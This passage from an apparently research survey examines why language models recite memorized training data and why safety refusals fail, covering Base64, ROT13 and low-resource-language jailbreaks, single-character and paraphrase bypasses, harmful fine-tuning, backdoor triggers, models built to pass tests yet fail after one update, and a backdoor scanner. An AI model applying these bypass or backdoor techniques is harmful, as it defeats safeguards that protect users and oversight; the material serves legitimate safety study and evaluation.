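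### Recitation without a strange prompt

If an open continuation is what matters, a model should also recite when it has no prompt at all. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, tested this on three base models with public training data. They collected 10,000 replies in each of five settings:

- only the marker that starts a document
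- the marker and one very common word
- everyday sentences
- sentences from unseen sources that resemble the training data
- the first 50 tokens of real training documents

They removed every test sentence that appeared verbatim in the training data, so that none could act as the opening of a memorized passage. One of their measures, near-verbatim recall, is the average share of a matching training document that the reply reproduces in long, almost exact stretches.

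With no prompt, this share was 3.5% for Comma, a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 2.9% after real openings. For OLMo 3 32B, it was 2.5% compared with 0.9%. For a third model, trained further on Danish text, it was 4.8% compared with 4.6% on the Danish data. Only OLMo 3's difference was statistically clear. The models recited about as much without a prompt as after a real opening, or more, except on the third model's older English training data, where it recited less. Most of the text recited without a prompt was licenses, code and templates with many copies in the training data.

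Recall was 4 to 57 times higher after real openings than after sentences of either kind. An everyday sentence is familiar English, but it sets the subject of the text that follows, and the likely continuations seldom include a memorized document.

Together, the two studies suggest that recitation depends partly on how much the prompt restricts what follows. A start marker opens every training document, so almost anything can follow it. Random tokens may also leave the continuation open because they give the model little to build on. In both cases, documents with many copies in the training data are among the most likely outputs. A repeated word restricts the continuation heavily until the model stops repeating it. On this view, entropy matters because it indicates how open the continuation is, and a continuation can be open without the model being confused. Comparing recitation after a start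 marker and after random tokens at equal entropy would show whether the strangeness of the prompt also affects recitation.

Research on special characters also suggests that familiarity matters. *Special Characters Attack* (2024) tested strings of symbols, some mixed with English letters, and describes them as stronger triggers of memorized data than simple repeated tokens. It proposes that a model may learn which text tends to accompany symbols because they are common in training data, for example around code and email addresses. The model also spread its next-token probability over fewer tokens after these strings than after random input, which normally means lower entropy.

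There is little evidence that the models recited training data, though. ChatGPT's rate of meaningful output reached 49%, but its rate of confirmed leaks reached only 3.6%. For Llama 2-Chat 70B, the figures were 12.5% and zero. Meaningful text after a meaningless prompt may be newly composed, so only the confirmed leaks are good evidence of memorization.

### What models do when they don't know

A model can have high entropy because it lacks knowledge that more training would supply, or because the text allows many good continuations. Several experiments have tested lack of knowledge by itself and found little sign that it makes a model recite training data.

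In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) asked Pythia, OLMo and Llama models for lists longer than the true answer. When asked for 25 planets in the solar system, one model named the eight planets, then Pluto and several asteroids, and then cycled through the asteroids again. Models typically gave correct answers first, then invented some, and finally repeated themselves. This order was far too regular to be chance for every combination of model and dataset they tested.

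Stronger models invented more answers. When asked about people who don't exist, Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters filled about 15% of the list with invented answers, while larger ones filled over 30%. The smaller models repeated themselves more. Nearly all post-trained models invented more when asked to list only facts they were sure of.

Ivgi and colleagues also looked for recitation, especially where a model abandoned its list and changed the subject. They searched training data for matching runs of 8 and 16 tokens, far shorter than the usual 50. The only matches longer than a few tokens were stock phrases, such as a standard opening line of code. They hypothesize that recitation comes from something other than uncertainty about facts, and that inputs unlike the training data make recitation more common. Their prompts were ordinary requests, so their finding doesn't conflict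 with the results for random tokens, but it does show that "the model is unsure" is too broad an explanation for recitation.

Their work also shows that low entropy doesn't prove that a model has learned the facts it needs to answer. Once a model has started inventing or repeating text, it may give the next token a high probability even without those facts.

A more general theory predicts that networks hedge on unfamiliar inputs. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs move away from the training data, a network's predictions often drift toward one constant. This constant is the value *f* that minimizes the average training error, (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*f*, *yᵢ*). It is the best answer the network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, it is the overall frequency of each label.

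They traced the drift to the network's internal signals, which became weaker in later layers when the input was unfamiliar. Terms that don't depend on the input then dominated the output. This can make a network cautious. In one experiment, a network earned 1 point for classifying an image correctly, lost 4 for a mistake and got 0 for abstaining. A blind guess among ten classes scores 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so abstaining is the better default. The network abstained more often as the images became noisier.

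For a language model, the equivalent constant would be the overall frequency of each token. Sampling from that distribution would produce a jumble of common words, and getting 50 tokens in the right order would be practically impossible. Yet random tokens made Llama 2 70B recite in more than a tenth of its replies, possibly because each token a language model writes becomes part of its input. The first few tokens may come from a broad, uncertain distribution but by chance form the start of a familiar document, which the model then continues from memory. This would also explain how high entropy can come just before text that the model predicts with great confidence.

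The theory may not apply fully to these prompts. Kang and colleagues tested mostly image models, and their only text experiment used a small classifier of product reviews. They also found that the drift can fail to occur on adversarial inputs, which are designed to produce a particular effect. This exception covers the inputs that maximize uncertainty but not the random tokens.

Post-training can change a language model's default response to unfamiliar inputs. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on trivia questions in three ways. When every question was paired with its true answer, the model increasingly invented answers as test questions became less familiar. When the questions that the base model knew little about were paired with "I don't know", it increasingly gave that response instead.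 A third version had the same number of "I don't know" examples, spread at random over familiar and unfamiliar questions, and its answers did not vary with familiarity. The model had learned its default response from the fine-tuning examples it knew little about.

These questions looked like the fine-tuning data and differed only in the knowledge they required, so the result may not extend to strings of random tokens. If it does, it could help explain why chat models reproduce so little training data after random input. Post-training may have taught them to respond to unclear messages by asking for clarification. Li and colleagues often saw such requests after glitch tokens. A base model, which has not had this training, continues the text.

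## Measuring refusal on unusual inputs

When a chat model answers a garbled message by asking what the user meant, it hasn't done anything unsafe. Tests of refusal on unusual inputs therefore have to check whether the model understood the request.

### Mismatched generalization and competing objectives

Wei and colleagues gave two explanations for bypasses, but only mismatched generalization is about coverage. It requires an input that pretraining covered and safety training did not.

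The other, competing objectives, is a conflict between following instructions and refusing. Post-training often adds to this conflict by penalizing the model for drifting far from its earlier behavior. A prompt can bring out the conflict, for instance by setting rules for the reply that an ordinary refusal would break. Wei and colleagues tested this with control prompts that kept the same structure but removed the conflict. One attack that set such rules worked on 8 of 32 harmful requests to GPT-4, but on none when they reversed the rules. The two versions are about equally unusual as text, so rarity can't explain the difference.

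The most effective attack on GPT-4 worked on 94% of the requests, but it combined both methods, so its success doesn't help tell the two explanations apart. The results for Claude v1.3 are clearer evidence that safety coverage matters. Anthropic had apparently trained it to refuse harmful role-play, and it refused nearly every role-play attack, including some that worked on GPT-4 at least half the time. It also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. But for every harmful request, at least one of the other attacks worked, so the protection didn't extend far beyond the kind of input the training covered.

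### Encoded requests and the capability confound

Wei and colleagues read the replies and sorted them into unsafe answers, refusals and unclear replies, which were off topic or showed the model hadn't understood. The table gives their results for Base64 and ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet.

| Model and form of request | Unsafe answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
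| GPT-4, plain English | 3% | 94% | 3% |
| GPT-4, Base64 | 34% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4, ROT13 | 16% | 22% | 62% |
| Claude v1.3, Base64 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Claude v1.3, ROT13 | 3% | 6% | 91% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Base64 | 3% | 6% | 91% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 6% of the Base64 requests, but it gave an unsafe answer to just 3%. Counting every reply other than a refusal as a bypass would give a success rate of 94%. This problem is called the capability confound. When an input is too strange for a model to understand, the model produces nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. The model then looks unsafe if researchers count missing refusals, and safe if they count harmful replies. GPT-4 was easier to misuse because it could read Base64.

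Base64 is the standard example of mismatched generalization, but the high rates in the table come from a version of the attack that also changed the format of the reply. When only the request was in Base64, GPT-4 complied with 3 to 5 of the 32 requests, depending on the surrounding instructions, and Claude complied with at most one. When the requests were in plain English, GPT-4 complied with one and Claude with none. The unfamiliar input format therefore explains only part of the high rates. All these rates are for models from spring 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest.

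Safety training normally uses only the canonical split of text into tokens, so splitting a plain request into non-canonical tokens could create a similar mismatch if the model can still interpret the request.

### Judging whether an answer is useful

Most later studies have too many replies to read by hand, so they use a judge, usually another language model, to score them. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) argues that a judge should measure both a model's willingness to answer and the quality of its answer. Earlier automated judges greatly overstated the success of bypasses compared with human ratings. One reason is that a model may comply but give a poor answer, because bypasses tend to make it less capable. Rewriting prompts the way bypasses do significantly reduced the model's ability to respond to them.

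*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) found that the choice of judge can change a study's conclusions. Judges with a structured scoring method, such as StrongREJECT, agreed better with people than did judges that gave one overall verdict.

AI judges can also be less reliable in other languages. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry group, describes a joint test led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with more than 6,000 prompts translated into ten languages. The AI judges' assessments differed substantially from those of human experts in several languages, most of all Japanese and Telugu. Japanese has plenty of text online, so the problem isn't confined to languages with little online text.

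*Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) compares the probabilities a model gives to fixed answers, so the model doesn't have to write a coherent reply. This avoids part of the confound by separating the model's preferences from its writing ability, but it can't show whether a freely written answer would have been useful to someone with bad intentions.

### Languages with little training text

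Languages are a more natural test than ciphers because they range from very common to very rare in training data. According to *LSR* (2026), a benchmark for West African languages, an earlier study found that safety training reduced harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages, which have a lot of text online, but by only 20% in low-resource ones.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) measured refusal in 23 languages, grouped by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. It tested three small open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each language.

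| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, Russian, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Hindi | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Burmese, Yoruba | 43.9% |

In the rarest group, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts, so they still distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones. The size of the drop varied between models. Gemma 2 9B refused 94.5% of harmful prompts in the most common languages and 70.3% in the rarest, while Qwen2.5 7B fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The coverage hypothesis predicts this steady decline, but Aziz and colleagues scored only refusal, so their results don't separate incomprehensible replies from dangerous ones.

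Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, offer the best evidence on how much this matters. They wrote or adapted 400 harmful prompts in English, had them translated into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, and gave all three versions to six models. Native speakers then scored a sample of 120 replies per model in each language, judging separately whether the reply was harmful, whether it was helpful and whether the model had understood the prompt. Each cell in the table gives the figures for English, Pidgin and Yoruba, in that order.

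| Model | Refused | Harmful reply | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69 / 67 / 55% | 13 / 12 / 6% | 98 / 98 / 92% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47 / 37 / 1% | 18 / 23 / 41% | 50 / 55 / 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38 / 36 / 0% | 16 / 31 / 31% | 74 / 68 / 31% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34 / 27 / 1% | 13 / 28 / 1% | 99 / 87 / 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21 / 8 / 0% | 34 / 46 / 11% | 82 / 50 / 8% |
| Aya 101 | 5 / 4 / 0% | 60 / 48 / 25% | 68 / 52 / 28% |

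Qwen3's results show both the confound and a real failure. In Yoruba, it refused almost none of the prompts, but it also understood very few of them, and only 1% of its replies were harmful. In Pidgin, which shares much of its vocabulary with English, it understood 87% of the prompts and gave harmful replies about twice as often as in English. Its abilities carried over to Pidgin better than its refusals did, as mismatched generalization predicts.

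The table also casts doubt on some of the refusal figures from Aziz and colleagues. Llama 3.1 8B was one of the three models they tested, and Yoruba was one of their rarest languages. If the model understood only 8% of Yoruba prompts, many of its failures to refuse them were probably not bypasses.

GPT-4o mini had the clearest failure in Yoruba, where its refusals almost disappeared and its harmful replies more than doubled. But its comprehension scores are hard to believe, since it surely understands more than half of English prompts. The share of English prompts it refused and the share it was scored as understanding add up to 97%, so the annotators may have counted its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of English prompts and scored 98% for comprehension.

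The effect also depended on the kind of harm. The six models together refused 52% of requests for harmful instructions in both English and Pidgin, and 27% of the replies to these requests were harmful in both languages. The higher rates in Pidgin therefore came from other categories, such as ethnic stereotypes, where a model may also lack the cultural knowledge to recognize the harm. All of these models were released before 2026 and some are small, so the results don't show how today's leading models behave in these languages.

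Safety training can also make answers less useful, and the loss varies by language. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (Yoon, Park and Ritter, 2026) compared versions of models with and without safety training. The loss was consistently larger for users of other languages than for English speakers, and users of several of those languages also got weaker protection. In some languages, answers seemed more useful after safety training, but only because the safeguards had failed to activate.

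### Recognizing harm without refusing

A model could comply with a harmful request in a rare language because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish these causes using the models' internal states. They averaged a model's states over harmful prompts in the ten most common languages, did the same for harmless prompts, and took the difference between the two averages as a "harmfulness direction" *v*. A prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its internal state *h* with *v*.

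Removing this direction from the internal states at a middle layer reduced refusal of harmful prompts to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models. The scores also separated harmful from harmless prompts in the rare languages. For most languages, a random harmful prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, even in languages where the model seldom refused.

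But harmful prompts in rare languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the model normally refuses. Adding more of the direction restored many of the refusals, but not all. The researchers then used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each rare language to adjust the cutoff and to decide when to add or remove the direction. This widened the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts from about 34 to 54.5 percentage points.

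Poor coverage seems to have weakened an existing signal, which is a less serious problem than having no safety training for the language. The result also partly supports the hidden-behavior hypothesis, since the model retains what it needs to refuse but doesn't use it reliably.

### A stray space after the chat template

Some bypasses come from changes that no human reader would notice. In *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024) found by accident that one extra space after the chat template, just before the model's reply, could stop a model from refusing. They tested eight open models of about 7 billion parameters on 100 harmful requests. The space raised the rate of harmful replies from 3% to 100% in Vicuna and from 21% to 58% in Mistral, but it had little or no effect on Llama 2 and Llama 3. The team counted any reply without typical refusal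 phrases as harmful. In a manual check of 80 replies, this method was right for 74.

The proposed explanation depends on tokenization. Spaces are common in English, but tokenizers usually merge a space with the word after it. A space gets its own token only in certain contexts, most often before a number. After the stray space, many models began their reply with a number, apparently the start of a list, and refusals are unlikely to begin with one.

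Other single characters also worked, although they produced gibberish more often. Lin and colleagues point out that many of the effective tokens, unlike glitch tokens, are very common in training data. A bypass therefore doesn't require a rare token. It depends on the context in which the model learned the token and the position where the token appears. Safety training would almost never have put a stray character, even a common one, right before the reply.

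Lin and colleagues also changed the coverage directly by fine-tuning one copy of Vicuna on 1,000 ordinary instructions and another on the same instructions with the space added. When requests included the stray space, the first copy gave harmful replies to 99% of them and the second to 23%. Fine-tuning can itself weaken refusal, but both copies were fine-tuned, so the difference between them is good evidence that including an input in the fine-tuning data can repair the failure. The repair was narrow, though, as other punctuation still led the second copy to give harmful replies.

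### Fluent requests that get past refusal

Ordinary text can also get past a model's safeguards. Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024), in *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, took 100 harmful requests and automatically generated about 1,000 fluent, related questions for each. They didn't tell the program that wrote the questions to evade safeguards. The questions were about as predictable to a language model as the original requests, so they weren't unusual as text.

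| Model | Original request worked | At least one of 1,000 related questions worked | Average number that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 36 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 45 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% | 123 |

The figures near 90% can mislead because a request counts as a success if just one question in a thousand gets an unsafe reply. On average, GPT-4o gave an unsafe reply to only 3.6% of the questions. Simple paraphrases worked 2.2% of the time, but at least one paraphrase worked for 67 of the 100 requests. When the researchers sent each original request to GPT-4o 100 times with some randomness, only three of the 100 requests produced an unsafe reply.

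These results weaken the claim that familiar inputs seldom cause bypasses. A success rate of 3.6% may be low, but a user can keep rephrasing. The judge scored only safety, though, so some successes may be vague answers or replies to questions that had become less harmful when rephrased.

A supporter of the coverage hypothesis can argue that the questions were familiar only from pretraining. A fluent question may still be unlike anything in the safety data, which would make it another example of mismatched generalization. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o, Gemma and Qwen had trained on the original requests, since these models refused all of them. They also found that success against GPT-3.5 Turbo fell when they allowed only questions very similar to the original request. Part of that fall may be because a stricter limit leaves fewer questions, and so fewer chances for one to work.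 They measured similarity to the original request, not to OpenAI's safety data, which is secret.

The coverage hypothesis can't be tested if the only evidence that a prompt was rare in the safety data is that it bypassed refusal, because every bypass would then confirm the hypothesis. To test it, researchers would need a model with public safety data and a measure of similarity chosen before the test. They could then compare bypass rates for requests that are equally clear and equally harmful but lie at different distances from that data. If bypasses were no more common at greater distances, the hypothesis would be wrong about them. Even if they were more common, coverage would not fully explain them, since Chang and colleagues found that partly different prompts bypassed refusal in models with the same training data.

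### What safety training changes inside a model

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided the problem of secret data by building an artificial version of the task. Each input combined an operation with material to apply it to, and only certain combinations were unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". The material came from an artificial grammar, and each operation replaced symbols according to a fixed rule. The team trained a small model on these inputs, taught it to follow instructions, and then taught it to respond to unsafe combinations with one fixed output, which represented refusal.

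They could then create each kind of bypass deliberately. For mismatched generalization, they used operations with two names, only one of which appeared in safety training. For competing objectives, they mixed safe and unsafe elements in one input. In the same model, one mixture bypassed the refusal 97.2% of the time and another 31.5%. Such mixtures apparently didn't occur in the safety data either, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations.

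To see what safety training had changed, they compared a layer's weights before and after it:

Δ*W* = *W*(after) − *W*(before)

This change had almost no effect on safe inputs. For unsafe inputs, it gave the internal state components that the old weights could hardly produce, which moved it away from the internal states of safe inputs. The team measured the separation as τ = ‖*a* − μᵤ‖ − ‖*a* − μₛ‖, where *a* is an input's internal state and μᵤ and μₛ are the averages for unsafe and safe inputs. A positive τ means the input is closer to the safe average. After safety training, safe and unsafe inputs formed distinct clusters, and stronger training methods moved the clusters further apart. Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models showed similar clusters on real instructions.

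Successful bypasses of both kinds hardly activated Δ*W*, so the model processed them much like safe inputs. Some resemblance to safe inputs is unsurprising, because Jain and colleagues examined only bypasses that had worked. But the pattern fits the lower harmfulness scores that Aziz and colleagues found in rare languages. It also suggests that safety training leaves the model's older abilities largely intact and adds a small correction, which an input can fail to activate because of poor coverage or for another reason.

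### Arguments that safety data can never cover enough

Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, argue that developers can't close all the gaps in safety data that may cause bypasses, because no set of human preferences could feasibly cover everything in the pretraining data. They add a third cause to the two from Wei and colleagues: some harmful topics are in the safety data but have too few examples for the model to refuse reliably. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Intrinsic Ethical Vulnerability of Aligned Large Language Models*, similarly argue that current methods create only local "safety regions".

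Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, give a formal argument that bypasses are unavoidable. They divide a prompt into a concept, which is what the prompt is about, and a query, which is how it asks. Their theorem rests on three main assumptions:

- The concept alone determines which answers are possible, and the query only changes their probabilities.
- Safety training makes harmful answers less likely but doesn't eliminate them.
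- By changing the query, an attacker can shift the probabilities toward harmful answers by up to a distance ε.

A bypass occurs when the total probability of harmful answers reaches a small threshold. For a concept with *n* possible answers, the chance that the attacker can find a bypass is at least

1 − γ(1 − Φ(*a* + ε√(*n* − 1))).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and *a* increases with the number of harmful answers. The factor γ measures how heavily safety training has concentrated models in the part of the safe region that the attacker can't reach. If Φ is 0.95 and γ is 1, the attacker succeeds at least 95% of the time. If γ is 20, the lower bound on the attacker's success rate is zero. So "unavoidable" applies only if safety training hasn't already pushed models deep into the safe region, as developers intend it to.

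The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that an attacker can move the model's answers far enough by changing the wording, whether the new wording is strange, fluent or a case of competing objectives. It contains no measure of how far a prompt lies from the safety data, so even if its assumptions hold, it doesn't show that poor coverage causes bypasses.

Safety data can't contain every kind of input, but a model may still refuse harmful requests of kinds it never saw in safety training. How well refusal carries over seems to vary widely. In Yoruba, Gemini 2.0 Flash refused 55% of harmful prompts and GPT-4o mini refused 1%. Google may have included more Yoruba in its safety training, or its model may have generalized better from other languages, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the data.

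## Testing whether the two failures share a cause

Most experiments so far measured only recitation or only refusal, so they can't show whether the two failures occur together. Better evidence comes from changes that could affect both, such as a different kind of post-training, further fine-tuning, or a trigger planted in the training data.

### The same passages in two related models

Nasr and colleagues took 1,000 passages that ChatGPT had recited when prompted with repeated words, and gave their openings to ChatGPT and a related model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct. ChatGPT completed 3.5% of the passages and GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct completed 75%. Allowing about five errors per passage raises these figures only to 7.5% and 84%, so few of ChatGPT's failed completions were nearly correct.

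The two models probably had different fine-tuning data, which suggests both memorized the passages in pretraining. The team thinks fine-tuning didn't erase them because it is far shorter than pretraining, and a model may need several passes over new data to forget old text.

The ChatGPT results are only weak evidence for the coverage hypothesis, because the comparison favored the strange prompt. That prompt had brought out all 1,000 passages, while their familiar openings brought out very few. But the researchers had these passages only because the strange prompt had worked, and it had thousands of chances to do so, while each opening apparently had one. A fairer test would start from passages that the instruct model reproduces and give both kinds of prompt the same number of attempts.

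The gap between the two models fits the hidden-behavior hypothesis better, although the chat format may account for part of it. In one published exchange, the team asked ChatGPT to continue a memorized passage about the BBC that broke off at the number of staff. ChatGPT treated the passage as a query and replied that the user hadn't provided complete information, which could be a learned evasion or just an effect of the format. The test also contained no harmful requests, so it didn't check whether the instruct model refuses them less often than ChatGPT, as it should if post-training hides both memorized text and unsafe abilities.

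### Fine-tuning and refusal

Fine-tuning allows a cleaner test because researchers can keep the prompts the same and change only the model. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and gave them to two chat models before and after fine-tuning. GPT-4 rated the harm in each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that got a 5.

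| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. Ten harmful examples were enough to raise GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate to 88.8%. That is too few to teach the model the content of hundreds of unrelated answers, so it must already have been able to write them.

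Poor coverage of the input can't explain the increase, because the instructions stayed the same. They were also in plain English and on topics the companies had explicitly prohibited, so safety training had probably covered them well. Qi and colleagues consider two possible explanations. The model may forget part of its safety training, or training it to be more helpful may work against its training to avoid harm. Forgetting could count as poor coverage only if coverage described the model's current state, and then any loss of refusal would count as poor coverage too.

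Coverage may still affect which refusals weaken first. Safety got worse more consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every harmless dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the safety data may have covered these topics less well, though the pretraining data could also be responsible.

### Fine-tuning and recitation

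Fine-tuning can also bring back memorized text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (March 2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn detailed plot summaries of book excerpts back into the original text. The excerpts were 300 to 500 words long, and GPT-4o wrote the summaries. The study then tested the models on summaries from 81 other books, collecting 100 replies per excerpt. It measured the share of a book's words that appeared in a matching run of at least five words in any reply, excluding phrases already in the prompt.

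Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored 7.4% on average, and its longest match was 26 words. After fine-tuning only on books by Haruki Murakami, the three models averaged 48.5% on 51 books by 32 other authors. Five randomly chosen pairs of training and test authors gave similar results. The average was lower, at 35.2%, when the training and test books were by the same author, probably because that group contained fewer bestsellers. A book's number of Goodreads ratings correlated at 0.70 with how much of it the models reproduced.

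One of Cooper's objections to the study is that most of the matches were short. In the test on other authors, 77% of the matching words were in runs of five to nine words. Only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more, and those words made up roughly 3% of an average book. But some long runs are hard to dismiss, since GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words.

Cooper also objected that the summaries might reveal the original wording. However, the overlap between a summary and its excerpt barely correlated with the length of the match. And 40% of GPT-4o's matches longer than 20 words came from a different excerpt than the one in the prompt, so the summary is unlikely to have supplied them. To estimate how many matches arise by chance, the researchers scored the test books against unrelated books and against the text the models wrote for those unrelated books, and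 got much lower figures. A book too new for the models to have seen would be a better control.

As another control, to test which kind of training text matters, the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same task with either Virginia Woolf's novels or machine-written stories, then tested them on Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Woolf's novels are out of copyright and almost certainly in the pretraining data, while the machine-written stories almost certainly are not. The models trained on Woolf recited about as much of Atwood's book as those trained on Murakami. Those trained on the machine-written stories showed only a slight increase in recitation and produced almost no long matches. Learning to expand summaries is therefore not enough to make the models recite memorized text again.

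The study concludes that the fine-tuning text has to overlap with the pretraining data. That is plausible, but Woolf's prose is also closer to Atwood's than machine-written stories are, and this control used only one test book. Fine-tuning on human-written novels published after the models' pretraining would help separate the effect of familiarity from that of style.

Meta published both the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, so the researchers could compare recitation before and after post-training. The base model scored as high as 92.0%. The post-trained model scored between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised the scores to between 49.7% and 80.3%. The same pattern appeared with two French novels, although the fine-tuning text was all in English. As the hidden-behavior hypothesis predicts for recitation, the text was there before post-training, became hard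 to extract afterward, and became easier to extract again after training on other books.

These results are a serious problem for the coverage hypothesis. Fine-tuning on more than 5,000 excerpts from Murakami made prompts of this kind far more familiar to the models, yet they recited more. The effect was large when the models had already seen the training texts and small when the texts were new. Poor coverage clearly isn't necessary for recitation, as was already suggested when Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued a famous novel in response to plain requests.

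However, the two failures may respond to different kinds of training text. Training on machine-written stories barely revived recitation, but training on Alpaca, which is also largely machine-written, clearly weakened refusal. This is weak evidence for separate causes, because the two studies used different models, tasks and amounts of data. A more direct test would be to give the 330 harmful instructions to models trained on Woolf and to models trained on the machine-written stories.

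### Failures that appear after one small update

In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) measured both refusal and the leaking of private information. They trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B to pass ordinary tests but fail after a single update on 32 harmless examples. The private information was a set of facts about invented authors that a well-behaved model should no longer reveal. The table shows the results before and after the update.

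| Model | Data for the update | Safe replies to harmful requests | Private answers recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | Alpaca | 97.5% → 97.3% | 0% → 0% |
| Altered Llama | Alpaca | 95.4% → 8.5% | 0% → 100% |
| Altered Mistral | Alpaca | 94.8% → 4.4% | 0% → 100% |
| Altered Mistral | Dolly | 94.8% → 8.0% | 0% → 17.5% |
| Altered Mistral | Math problems | 94.8% → 85.3% | 0% → 0% |

An ordinary update can thus bring out either failure without any strange input. But updating Mistral on Dolly made it almost completely unsafe while recovering few private answers, so the two failures don't have to appear together. The comparison is limited because the team apparently trained a separate version of each model for each failure. Also, the private answers were facts given in reply to questions, and recovering them doesn't require a 50-token match. Bakman and colleagues don't claim that such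 fragile models arise in normal training, and the original models in their tests held up well.

They also prove that prompts alone can't detect this kind of weakness. Suppose two neighboring layers multiply an input first by a matrix *W*₁ and then by *W*₂. For any invertible matrix *A*, replacing *W*₁ with *AW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*A*⁻¹ leaves the output unchanged, because

*W*₂*A*⁻¹*AW*₁ = *W*₂*W*₁.

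Training, however, updates each layer separately. If *G* is the gradient of the error with respect to the product *W*₂*W*₁, a small step of size α changes that product by about

−α(*W*₂(*A*ᵀ*A*)⁻¹*W*₂ᵀ*G* + *GW*₁ᵀ*A*ᵀ*AW*₁).

This change depends on *A*, so two models can answer every prompt identically and then behave differently after the same update. In principle, a model that never recites training data or gives unsafe answers may have lost these behaviors or may still be capable of them. Researchers have to examine or change the weights to tell which.

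### Glitch tokens in optimized inputs

Under-trained tokens, also called glitch tokens, may be another link. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, used an automated search to build inputs that cause various failures, including profanity, endless replies and disclosure of a hidden system prompt. Glitch tokens appeared repeatedly in these inputs, mostly for Llama 2.

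The coverage hypothesis predicts this finding, but the finding doesn't show that the glitch tokens caused the failures. Ordinary punctuation was also very common in these inputs, and the search often succeeded when limited to other sets of characters. To test the glitch tokens' role, researchers could replace them with well-trained tokens that spell the same text. Revealing a system prompt also isn't recitation as defined here, since that text comes from the current conversation, not the training data.

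### Planted triggers

Some rare inputs cause unsafe behavior because someone trained the model to respond to them that way. An attacker can plant such a response, called a backdoor, by adding training examples in which a certain word or phrase, the trigger, always comes with harmful output. Qi and colleagues built one by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples that contained three added words and 100 refusals that didn't. The model then gave harmful replies to 4.2% of test instructions without the words and 63.3% with them.

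A backdoor trigger works because the fine-tuning data covered it directly, which is the opposite of what the coverage hypothesis proposes, although from the outside it looks like a strange input that defeats safety training. A trigger doesn't have to be rare. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes earlier work in which the trigger was ordinary context, such as the current year in a system prompt.

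Backdoors also connect unsafe behavior with memorization. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, found that models with backdoors tend to memorize the examples that planted them. They used this to build a scanner that looks for an unknown trigger:

1. It gives the model only the chat-template text that comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different sampling settings. These often include planted examples, complete with the trigger.
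2. It looks for strings that recur across the outputs.
3. It puts parts of these strings in front of ordinary prompts and looks for three effects. The other tokens in the prompt give a real trigger little attention, the output becomes more predictable, and the reply differs from the model's usual one.
4. It flags the model if any of the ten best candidates changes the replies enough.

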